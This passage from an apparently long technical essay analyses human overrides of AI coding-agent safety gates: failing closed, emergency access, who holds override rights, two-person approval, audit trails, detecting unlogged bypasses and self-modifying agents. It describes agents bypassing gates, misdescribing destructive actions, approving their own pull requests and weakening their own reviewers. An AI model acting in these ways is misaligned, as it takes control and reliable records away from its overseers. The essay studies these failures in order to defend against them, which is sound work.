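When a gate fails to answer, Codex and Claude Code usually block the action even though the gate has not classified it as safe or unsafe. This approach is called *failing closed*. Codex has used it since *Add guardian approval MVP*, an early code change that treated a timeout, a failed start or an unreadable answer from the reviewer as a refusal. Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

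In an emergency, it matters whether the gate is down or has denied the action. By the earlier inequality, a user should run the action only if H/D is below (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that the action is dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the gate is down, q stays at 0.1%, and the user should run the action unless H is more than about 1,000 times D. After a denial, q is about 17%, and the limit falls to about five times D.

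This calculation assumes that the gate failed for reasons unrelated to the action, which isn't always true. Claude Code's classifier can fail to give a verdict because another safety check has blocked the material, and that may be a warning sign. An attacker might also try to crash the reviewer. The gate should therefore fail closed by default, with a person reviewing each action until it works again. Claude Code makes this harder than it should be because it leaves these blocks out of its list of recent denials, so the user can't retry them from there.

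A working gate can also wrongly block an urgent action, such as a deploy that would end an outage. For the most predictable cases, designers can let people restore a known earlier version without the full checks, which would have helped Meiklejohn during his concert. Less predictable cases need *emergency access*, a prepared override that is time-limited and reviewed afterwards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a control of this kind, AC-3(10), in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation that adopts it defines in advance when people may override an automated access control and which roles may do so, and the system logs each override. NIST's examples of suitable conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical work. AC-3(10) sets no time limit, but under a separate control, AC-2(2), the system automatically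 removes or disables emergency accounts after a period the organisation chooses.

Chemical plants have a similar problem with *interlocks*, automatic devices that, for example, close a valve before a tank overflows. Staff sometimes have to disable one for testing or repair while the plant is running. The international standard IEC 61511 allows this only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough, and it calls for written procedures to control how the interlock is disabled and restored. US process safety rules require employers, before making a change, to establish its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

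For agents, the most useful part of these rules is the requirement for substitute protection. Suppose a payment service is down and the gate blocks the deploy that would repair it. The engineer on call opens emergency access, states the reason and backs up the database. The access permits deploys to that one service for 30 minutes, and the engineer watches each command. The gate still reviews everything else, whereas a disabled interlock provides no protection until someone restores it. After 30 minutes, the access ends automatically.

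## Who should hold the right to override

An *override right* is the authority to override a given class of blocked actions. In Codex and Claude Code, it belongs by default to the user who started the agent. This makes sense when the agent tries to delete the user's own old branches, but less sense when a branch belongs to a colleague, who would lose work if the user approved the deletion by mistake.

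### Five candidates

An organisation could give the right to override to the person who assigned the task, the owner of the affected system, a security team, two people who must agree, or an outside body such as a regulator or auditor. The entries in this table are judgements about how these roles usually work, not measurements.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the case | Independence from the deadline | Availability | Exposure to pressure |
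|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who gave the task | Knows what they meant, but perhaps not what the command affects | Low | Usually at hand | High, from managers and from the agent's own explanations |
| Owner of the affected system | Knows what could break and who depends on it | High, unless they share the project | Working hours, or on call | Moderate, from colleagues who are waiting |
| Security team | Knows common attacks, but little about the project | High | Round the clock only in large organisations | Moderate, from managers who want a release |
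| Two people jointly | Good, if each looks separately | Depends on the more independent of the two | Worse than either alone | Lower, unless one defers |
| Outside body | Poor | Very high | Days or weeks | Low from the project, but it may depend on the organisation for information |

The person who gave the task is the best judge of what they asked for, but may bear only part of the harm. Let k be the share of the harm H that falls on whoever decides. With q again the probability that the blocked action is dangerous and D the cost of delay, that person gains from overriding whenever

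q < D / (D + kH).

If H is fifty times D, the limit is about 2% for a person who bears all of the harm and about 29% for one who bears a twentieth of it. With 17% of blocks correct, as in the earlier calculation for auto mode, the person who bears a twentieth of the harm would override a typical block even though the organisation would lose by it.

The system's owner has an incentive to refuse an override even when the block is a false alarm, because they would suffer any harm but often gain nothing from the finished task. A manager responsible for both the project and the system would weigh the possible harm against the benefit of finishing the task, but may be too senior to know the details of the project or the system.

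A security team can judge whether a server is a safe destination for company data, but it would have to ask someone else whether three branches are still needed. An outside body is too slow to rule on single commands, so it is more useful for approving the policy behind them. Such a body might have helped with the AISI evaluation, where the institute that wanted the results had also accepted the risk of open internet access.

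### Assigning rights by reversibility and ownership

AWS advises its customers to sort agent actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: those an agent may take alone, those it must notify somebody about, and those that need approval. Reversibility limits the harm a wrong override can do, but an organisation also has to ask whose property is at risk when it decides who may override.

| Whose property is at risk | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
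|---|---|---|
| The user's own | The user | The user, with a stated reason and a second automated review |
| A colleague's or another team's | The owner | The owner and a second person who did not start the agent |
| Shared systems and company secrets | The system's owner or the engineer on call | The system's owner and the security team |
| People outside the organisation | Someone with the outside party's permission | Nobody inside the system (a hard denial) |

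The user can decide alone whether an agent may delete the user's own merged branches. If a branch belongs to a colleague, the user has to ask that colleague, which may take one message. The colleague's consent is enough because the deletion is easy to undo. If an agent wants to delete a database that several teams use, the system's owner knows what depends on it, and the security team can check whether an injected instruction prompted the request. If an agent wants to send customer records to an unknown server, no employee can consent for the customers, so the denial should be final.

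Whether an action is reversible can change with circumstances. A deleted database is easy to restore only if the backup works, and the deletion of a branch becomes permanent when the last copy is gone. The harness or the system's owner should classify the action, because the agent may describe a deletion as harmless to finish its task. If nobody knows whether the action is reversible, the stricter rule should apply.

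The right person may also be unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit on each request, after which a secondary reviewer takes over or the system applies a safe default. For a blocked action, the safe default is to leave it blocked, with emergency access for cases that cannot wait.

### Managed settings

These assignments have little effect if every user can edit the settings that implement them. Claude Code reads its settings from the user's own files, from the project and from a managed source that administrators control. When these sources conflict, the managed setting takes precedence. An administrator can therefore forbid a command or disable bypass mode for everyone and still let users write narrow rules for their own work.

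These limits apply only inside the harness, so the permissions on a shared database also have to match the assigned rights. Administrators who write the managed settings can exempt every user with one edit, which is a reason to control changes to the gate more strictly than a single override.

### Two-person approval and how deference weakens it

*Separation of duties* means that no single person can both request a sensitive action and approve it. Banks have long applied it to large payments, so that fraud requires two people to collude and a mistake has to get past both. Two-person approval applies the same idea to overrides.

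Even with the best display in Hossain's experiment, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.28. One person is therefore not selective enough for cases where H is fifty times D, which need a ratio below about 0.1. If two such people decide independently and both must agree, they would approve about 6% of unsafe requests and about 74% of harmless ones. This lowers the ratio to 0.08, which meets the requirement.

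The benefit disappears quickly if the second person defers to the first. Let d be the chance that the second person accepts the first approval without checking. The pair then approves a dangerous action with probability

o × (d + (1 − d) × o),

where o is the chance that one person approves it alone. The same formula gives the approval rate for harmless requests. If d is 10%, the ratio is already slightly above the limit, and if d is 50%, it is 0.19. Two inattentive people are also a poor check even when neither defers. Two independent reviewers who decided like the testers in Anthropic's study would still approve 73% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked.

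When two people review an override, each may check less carefully because they rely on the other. A junior engineer may also not want to contradict a senior one. If both read the same misleading explanation from the agent, they will tend to make the same mistake even if neither defers to the other. It helps if the second person decides before learning the first person's answer, looks at the affected system directly, and works for the team that would suffer the harm.

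Agents create another way to meet the rule without serving its purpose. If an agent has its own account, its user may be able to approve the agent's pull request. The code-hosting service then records different accounts as author and approver, even though only one human was involved.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior approval for some AI-assisted changes. According to the summary in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes.

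Amazon told Fortune that engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted work, and said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can add checks to its critical systems without requiring senior approval for all AI-assisted work.

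Even if the rule existed, seniority may not have been the right qualification. Amazon says the one incident involving AI tools began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer from another team could easily have approved the same change, while someone who maintained the affected system would have been more likely to know the page was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the error affect more than it should have. A limit on how far one change could spread would have helped even if every approver had missed the mistake.

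### Singapore's framework for financial agents

In finance, the person who gives an agent its task and the owner of the system it acts on often work for different companies. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology companies. SAFR proposes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

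According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint works from a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. It verifies the agent's identity against a register, then compares the action with the institution's rules, which can include limits set by the customer. It decides whether to deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe the action, and logs every decision. Fintech News Singapore explains that an observed action goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring.

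*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that affect the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money involved, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells monitoring software for this kind of system. He also quotes the criticism in SAFR that escalation today amounts to "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline for an answer.

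SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Each institution adapts it to its own systems, so a bank must still decide which employee receives an escalated payment and whether anyone may reverse a denial.

A planned trial divides the authority more explicitly. In The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun describes agents that would move a company's money between accounts. The company would set each agent's mandate, while the bank would set the controls and decide the terms for accepting each instruction. The company's treasurer could presumably widen the mandate but not overrule the bank's refusal.

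This only works if the bank can tell an agent from its customer. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that Chia warned customers not to give agents their login details, partly because a bank cannot know whether an agent using them is acting within its instructions. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let the bank know whom an agent represents and what authority it has.

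### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires that people hold a related power over high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets human overseers "disregard, override or reverse" an output, or decide not to use the system at all. Overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which matters when a task such as a database migration is half finished. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

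Article 14 concerns people who overrule an AI system's output, for example a recruiter who rejects its ranking of applicants. It does not give anyone a right to exempt an agent from review. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim gives little support to releasing a dangerous action without further checks, even if a gate's denial counts as an output that the overseer must be able to override.

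The article also requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second person cannot merely countersign. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, someone can lose their liberty over a false match, but the requirement does not apply in these fields if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

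These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the first high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and others to August 2028.

### Authority that depends on evidence

Another way to restrict the right to override is to require people to prove their case before they use it. Ali (2026) tested this restriction in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, with language models as reviewers. No people took part, and the models overruled another agent's proposals, not a gate's denials.

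In each task, a model proposed one of seven options. It had to satisfy a protected constraint first, then find the best overall result. In 96 spatial tasks, the options were policies at different distances from the preferences of seven imaginary parties. From the policies close enough to one protected party, the model had to choose the one with the smallest total distance from all seven. A second call to the same model reviewed the proposal and recommended an option.

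Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under broad authority, a recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it. Under evidence-gated authority, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it, which a program checked against the task's data. The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each faced every task three times, once with a correct proposal, once with one that broke the constraint, and once with one that was allowed but not the best.

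Under broad authority, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The evidence rule prevented all of these replacements by design, and it did not reduce the number of rule-breaking proposals that the reviewers turned into the best option. It also blocked improvements to proposals that were allowed but not the best, though on the spatial tasks it blocked only two such improvements with Qwen and six with Mistral.

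The evidence rule did much more harm in a second set of 96 tasks, in which the models chose portfolios of public projects with limits on cost and on coverage of a protected group. The reviewers could often have improved an acceptable portfolio, but the rule prevented them from doing so. The share of these cases that ended with the best option fell by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

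The better rule therefore depends on how often the original proposals are correct. Among proposals that satisfy the constraint, let π be the share that are correct, G the gain from protecting them and L the loss from forbidding improvements. The evidence rule gives more best outcomes when

πG > (1 − π)L, or equivalently π > L / (G + L).

| Tasks | Model | G (points) | L (points) | Evidence rule is better if π exceeds |
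|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | 88.5 | 2.1 | 2.3% |
| Spatial | Mistral | 88.5 | 6.3 | 6.6% |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 59.4 | 51.0 | 46.2% |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 40.6 | 87.5 | 68.3% |

Asking the reviewers for a recommendation every time might have caused part of the damage, so Ali reran 48 of the spatial tasks and explicitly let the reviewers retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated, so giving a reviewer the option to escalate does not ensure that it will.

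The results apply to people only by analogy. The spoiling rates describe two small models choosing from tables, and a person who overrules a gate may do far better or worse. But the same trade-off applies to people. Requiring evidence for an override protects correct blocks, but it also stops people who are right and cannot prove it.

Such a requirement would prevent some share x of wrong human overrides and some share y of justified ones. If people are as selective as in Hossain's best case and 17% of blocks are correct, the requirement does more good than harm if x/y is above about 3.4 when H is five times D, or above about 0.34 when H is fifty times D. Even a crude requirement can therefore help when the possible harm is large, but when it is small, the requirement is worthwhile only if it distinguishes well between good and bad overrides.

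### Bottlenecks, concentrated power and blame

Restricting the right to override makes people wait for someone who holds it. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Overrides should be a small part of that oversight. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user after a denial in only 3 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, an organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would have 300 such decisions a day, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. Users could make many of these decisions themselves if the actions affect only their own property.

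Waiting is a more serious problem if it leads people to bypass the gate. Suppose a stricter rule halves the share of correct blocks that people override, from 50% to 25%, so the share that stands rises from 50% to 75%. If users then take a third of dangerous actions outside the gate, the number that stay blocked falls back to its original level. An organisation that restricts overrides therefore also has to limit bypasses and answer requests quickly. AWS warns against the opposite mistake of sending every action to human review.

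Restricting override rights to a few people also concentrates power. An attacker who wants a blocked action to run has fewer people to deceive, and a small team could release actions for its own benefit or block other people's work. Dividing the rights by system reduces this danger, because the owner of the payment service then has no authority over the customer database. Everyone can still be allowed to stop an agent.

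The approver may also take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a person in a complex automated system may likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, applies the idea to AI, warning that it may be unfair to blame the people with the final say if the system moves too fast for them to check or encourages them to trust it.

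An approver who expects punishment for a bad override but none for a needless refusal will refuse too often, which makes the bottleneck worse. Approvers still need some responsibility, because with nothing to lose they have little reason to look closely. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for what they could have found out with the time and information they had. If an engineer approves the deletion of a database after skipping an available check of its backups, the engineer shares the blame. If the prompt showed only a raw command and the company expected an answer within seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval process.

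## What record an override should leave

Whether an approver deserves blame for a bad override depends on what they could have known at the time. People often misremember this after an incident, sometimes in their own favour. An organisation therefore needs an *audit trail*, which is a protected, time-ordered record from which others can reconstruct who decided what, when and on what evidence.

### An example record

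Suppose a payment service fails at night, and the gate blocks the deploy that would fix it. The engineer on call uses emergency access to release the deploy. Payments recover within minutes, but in the morning 38 customers report that the company charged them twice.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists five things to record whenever someone bypasses a gate in an emergency: who is responsible, why they did it, what the exception covers, what evidence they had when they decided, and what has to happen afterwards. She argues that a gate can be unsafe if it allows no exceptions when delay is harmful, but that it becomes optional whenever people are under pressure if its exceptions leave no lasting record. This is design advice, not an experimental result. The invented record below includes her five items and adds the gate's decision, the exact action and the outcome.

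| Field | Entry | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Deploy build 41 to the live payment service | What the person allowed |
| Gate's decision | Denied at 02:09 by reviewer version 3.2 under policy version 18: "changes how payments are stored; two tests unfinished" | What the gate objected to, and whether today's gate would object too |
| Evidence shown | Error log, list of code changes, "212 of 214 tests complete", confirmation of a backup at 02:12 | What the person could have known |
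| Identity and authority | Engineer on call for payments, by name; the agent's own identity, listed separately | Who decided, and whether they had the right to |
| Stated reason | "Customers can't pay. This build restores the connection, and I have backed up the database." | What the person thought the gate had missed |
| Scope and expiry | One deploy of build 41, between 02:14 and 02:44 | Whether later actions had permission |
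| Outcome | Deployed at 02:17; payments recovered at 02:21; 38 double charges found at 09:30 | What the action did |
| Follow-up | Head of payments to review within two working days; open until all refunds are complete | Whether anyone dealt with the consequences |

The investigators must first establish whether the override caused the double charges, since customers may have pressed "pay" twice during the outage. They use the gate's reason to find the two unfinished tests. One of these covers repeated payments, and it fails when they run it on build 41, so the gate's objection was justified.

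The evidence field helps them judge the engineer fairly. The screen showed only the number of completed tests, so the engineer had no sign that one of the missing tests covered double charging. The engineer could have opened the full list, but much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen. A second reviewer might also have noticed at the time that the stated reason didn't address the problem the gate had flagged, since a backup protects against lost data.

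The outcome field has to stay open long enough for harm to appear. At 02:21 this override looked like a success. Jarmak advises keeping late outcomes attached to the original decision, because otherwise failures found after the review count as successes. She also warns against recording only the actions that ran. An organisation that deletes refused, changed or expired requests can't tell how often its staff uphold a block. If an override lets an agent change its code or rules, the record also needs to link to whatever the agent later builds on that change.

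### Protecting the record from changes

The engineer and the agent could both benefit from a more flattering record, so neither should be able to edit it. The record should be kept in *append-only* storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. A correction becomes a new entry that refers to the one it corrects. Separate administrators should run the storage, since an engineer who controls the payment servers could alter a log kept on them.

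A *cryptographic hash* makes changes detectable. It is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁),

where rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Anyone who alters record 412 changes its hash and every later one. An administrator with control of the whole log could recompute them all, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that someone else controls.

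A chain protects the order and content of the records, but it doesn't stop someone from using a genuine approval for a different action. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, address this with a design in which the approver's signature covers both the action and the evidence:

signature = Sign(K, C ‖ H(E)).

K is the approver's private key, C is a structured description of the action, its target and how to reverse it, and H(E) is the hash of the evidence. If an agent tried to use the engineer's approval for build 42, C would differ and the signature would no longer match. If someone later replaced the evidence with a version that named the missing tests, H(E) would differ.

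The signature goes into a certificate along with the policy version, a validity period and the identity allowed to carry out the action. A separate program called a broker holds the credentials for the live systems. Before acting, the broker checks the certificate and compares the system's current state with the state in the evidence. Afterwards it signs an outcome record and links it to the certificate. The agent can't act alone as long as the live systems accept commands only from the broker.

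He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 sample actions, each submitted five times. The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, and a certificate took up 3.4 kilobytes on average. These figures show that the checks need little time and storage, but not how the design would perform in production, because the prototype ran on one workstation with simulated target systems. In the same test, 0.4% of admissions violated the safety policy or what people had intended, so a valid certificate does not guarantee that an action is safe.

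A matching hash proves only that the evidence hasn't changed since the approval. The evidence may have been false from the start, which He and Yu count among the remaining risks, and the approver may not have read it. He and Yu's approval screen shows a summary of the evidence, so the record should keep that summary as well as the files behind it. In the payment example, the names of the missing tests were in the full evidence but not on the screen.

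He and Yu argue that emergency overrides should go through the same system under stricter conditions: a narrow scope, a short-lived certificate and a mandatory review afterwards. This makes sense when the gate is working and someone disagrees with its decision. If an outage has also disabled the certificate system, the engineer needs another way in, and that route needs its own log on equipment the outage does not affect.

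### Separate identities for people and agents

Suppose the agent had deployed build 41 under the engineer's account. The server's log would show only the engineer's name, so investigators could not tell whether the engineer typed the command, the agent ran it with the engineer's approval, or the agent ran it without asking. The engineer could blame the agent for their own mistake, or take the blame for a command they never saw.

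In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents not use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. Each running agent should have its own lasting identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it. The identity has to belong to the agent rather than the model, since ten copies of the same model may be working at once.

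Jarmak favours a different arrangement in a data-access service she runs. Requests use the caller's identity, so the agent can't gain more access than the person already has, and the log names that person. The service does not allow changes to data, so the loss of detail in the log is less serious. For agents that can make changes, an organisation can get both benefits by logging the agent and the person in separate fields and allowing only what both have permission to do.

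The approval also has to come from something the agent cannot operate, such as a security key that the engineer must touch. If the agent can click the approval button in the engineer's open session, a signature in the engineer's name is little evidence that the engineer approved the override.

### Finding a bypass that left no record

An override leaves a record because the gate has to release the action, but a bypass may not appear in the gate's log. To find bypasses, the organisation can check whether each action in the affected system's own log has a matching permission.

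The table does this for one night on the payment service. The gate and the engineer issued four permissions, and the server recorded four deploys.

| Deploy in the server's log | Permission issued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build 39 at 01:10 | Gate approval at 01:09 | Match |
| Build 41 at 02:17 | Override for one deploy, valid until 02:44 | Match |
| Build 41 at 02:51 | The same override, already used and expired | No valid permission |
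| Build 42 at 03:05 | None | No valid permission |
| None | Gate approval for build 43 | Unused |
| None | Gate approval for build 44 | Unused |

The totals agree, but two of the four deploys had no valid permission, so the comparison must match each deploy by build, target and time, and count each one-time permission only once. The first unmatched deploy may be a repeat that the engineer ran from a terminal. The second might be an agent's bypass or a manual deploy that never needed the gate's approval. If agents have their own identities, the server's log will show which it was. An unused approval is usually harmless, because agents change their plans, but it could also mean that the action ran somewhere that keeps no log.

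Standing exceptions would fill the list of unmatched actions with false leads. The harness can prevent this by giving each allow rule a number and logging that number whenever the rule lets an action through. The organisation also learns how much each rule exempts. That information could have drawn attention to rules that allow any Python program.

This method works best for a few important systems with good logs, such as production servers and shared code repositories. It cannot find a bypass that the affected system does not record, such as someone reading a file on a server that logs only changes. It is also less exact when one approved script makes many changes, because investigators must decide which of them the approval covered.

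Comparing the two lists finds bypasses that have already happened. To find routes that nobody has used yet, an organisation has to try to bypass its own approval step. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that only a person could make, but an audit found scripts that skipped it when a component was missing, so the system could report that an approval step existed while an action went around it. She recommends disabling each component in turn in an isolated copy of the system, then checking that a rejected action cannot go through by any route, even with an expired approval.

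### Measuring how people review

Together, records of individual overrides also provide evidence about the people making them. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking six measures for human reviewers: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each decision, the share of cases passed to someone else, the override rate, and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

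These measures can mislead a manager who looks at only one. Suppose 12 override requests arrive each hour and a careful decision takes six minutes. One reviewer can handle ten an hour, so after four hours eight requests are waiting and a new one waits 48 minutes. If the reviewer spends only five minutes on each, the queue stops growing. Queue age then looks healthy, although each decision gets less attention than it needs. A short decision time doesn't prove carelessness either, because an experienced engineer may recognise a familiar false alarm in seconds.

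The override rate is especially easy to misread. With v as the share of blocks that are correct, and o and g as the chances that a person overrides a correct block and a false alarm, the rate is

R = vo + (1 − v)g.

Very different values of v, o and g can produce the same R. In the invented example below, each of three teams has 100 blocks and overrides four of them.

| | Good gate | Timid staff | Widespread bypassing |
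|---|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 96 | 17 | 17 |
| False alarms | 4 | 83 | 83 |
| False alarms overridden | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Blocked actions run outside the gate | 0 | 0 | 79 |

The first team overrides every false alarm and nothing else. The second leaves 79 harmless actions blocked, perhaps because its members fear blame. The third team's members run those 79 actions themselves in a terminal. The gate's log looks the same for the second and third teams, so a reader can tell them apart only from the affected system's log. To tell the first team from the second, someone has to count the false alarms in a random sample of the blocks that staff upheld.

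Planted errors can measure o directly, which is valuable because nobody has published a rate for real users. The organisation imitates a dangerous request that the gate has correctly blocked, ensures it can't run, and records whether the person overrides the block. Planted false alarms measure g in the same way, so the organisation can calculate o/g for its own staff. Reid and colleagues suggest using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. For past cases whose right answer is uncertain, they propose having people first judge the case with enough time and resources, then comparing that judgement with decisions made under a normal workload.

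Small tests give only a rough estimate of o. If a team overrides two of 20 planted dangerous requests, the estimate is 10%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Frequent planting also changes the behaviour being measured, because people who expect danger look harder for it. The organisation should therefore keep planted cases rare, tell staff that they exist, and combine results over many months.

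### Logging duties in the EU and NIST's controls

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period.

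None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them along with the other high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

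The logging rules require much less than the example record contains. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification, where Article 14 already requires two people to verify a match. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a reason for an override or a copy of what the person saw. The rules also won't cover many coding agents, which fall outside the high-risk categories. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because an attacker can wait longer than that before using a leaked password.

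A deployer also has to show that its human oversight is real, and an override record supplies much of the evidence. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says companies tend to rely on an organisation chart. It says they should instead name the reviewer and document the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

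NIST's SP 800-53, which includes the emergency-access controls AC-3(10) and AC-2(2), also has controls for logs. AU-3 requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-9 protects logs against unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and an optional addition requires storing them on a physically separate system. AU-10 requires evidence that a particular person, or a process acting for them, performed an action. AU-6 requires the organisation to review the logs at intervals it chooses. These controls would cover most of the example record, but the basic version of AU-3 does not require the person's reason or the evidence they saw.

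### Privacy, volume and unread logs

Managers can use detailed records to monitor employees. If a log times every decision, a manager could use it to punish slow reviewers, who would then approve faster. The EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers may also have to assess the effects on data protection. An organisation can reduce the problem by reporting workload and decision times by team and opening individual records only for a review or an incident.

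The evidence may also contain passwords or customer data, and copying these into a permanent log would create a new target for thieves. A safer design keeps the evidence in restricted storage with a deletion date and puts only its hash in the permanent log. Until the evidence is deleted, auditors can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it. Hashing alone doesn't hide short, predictable values such as phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number and compare the results. The system should therefore add secret random data before hashing.

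Storage space is a weaker objection. At 3.4 kilobytes each, certificates for a million actions a day would take up about 0.6 terabytes over six months, though the evidence behind them could need far more. Full override records are much rarer, at most about 300 per million actions at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. The time people spend explaining their overrides is a larger burden than storage, so only actions that are hard to undo or affect someone else should require written reasons.

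The most serious objection is that nobody will read the records, much as nobody at Citigroup checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Software can compare actions with permissions every day and send only the mismatches to a person. Someone independent of the project should review every override of an irreversible action and a random sample of the other overrides.

Reid and colleagues also suggest testing whether the records are usable. Reviewers take a sample of completed work and try to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation measures their accuracy and the time they take. If the reviewers can't work out why the engineer released build 41, then even a record well protected by hashes needs better fields.

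The person who made the override should also receive the result. The engineer who released build 41 was probably asleep when the complaints arrived. Without the follow-up, the engineer might remember only that payments recovered four minutes after the deploy.

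## Overrides in systems that change their own code or rules

A *self-modifying system* is an agent system that can change its own code, prompts, tools or review rules, so that later work runs on the changed version. When a person overrides a block on a single action, such as a deploy, the override allows that action once. But if the block was on a change to the reviewer's instructions, the override affects every later verdict until somebody undoes the change.

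### What one overridden change can cost

Suppose an agent proposes to shorten its automated reviewer's instructions because reviews are slow. The reviewer blocks the change, but the engineer in charge overrides the block. The shorter instructions cut the reviewer's catch rate from 89% to 60%. If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reviewer now misses an average of 4.0 of them, up from 1.1.

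The extra misses continue until somebody restores the old instructions. If the agent takes n actions a day, a share p of them are dangerous, the catch rate falls from c₀ to c₁, and the repair comes after T days, the expected number of extra misses is

X = n × p × (c₀ − c₁) × T.

At 10,000 actions a day, that is 2.9 extra misses a day, or 87 a month, whereas overriding a block on a single action lets through at most one dangerous action. The 87 misses would also be harder to find because the gate's log would list them as ordinary approvals.

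The length of T depends on how soon someone reviews the system. *Layered Mutability* (2026), an analysis of agents that rewrite themselves, therefore treats slow review as a separate risk factor.

A weaker gate also lets through more bad changes to itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, illustrates this with a system that becomes 1% less compliant with its safety rules each generation. After 50 generations, it has lost about 40% of its compliance (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The same decline would reduce a catch rate of 89% to 54%. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that nobody ever corrects a loss. The survey does give a reason to expect losses more often than gains. Safety checks take time and reduce performance, so a process that selects for performance tends to remove them unless its score also counts safety.

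### How Ouroboros reviews changes to itself

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a working system, a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own harness. One running copy, called Hope, has talked with about 3,600 people since February 2026 through channels such as Telegram and email. People report faults and suggest features, and Hope decides which changes to make. For example, when people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates.

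A change to the harness goes through these steps:

1. The owner has already chosen one of three modes. *Light* blocks all edits to the system's own code. *Advanced* allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the system. *Pro* allows edits to the protected files too, subject to review.
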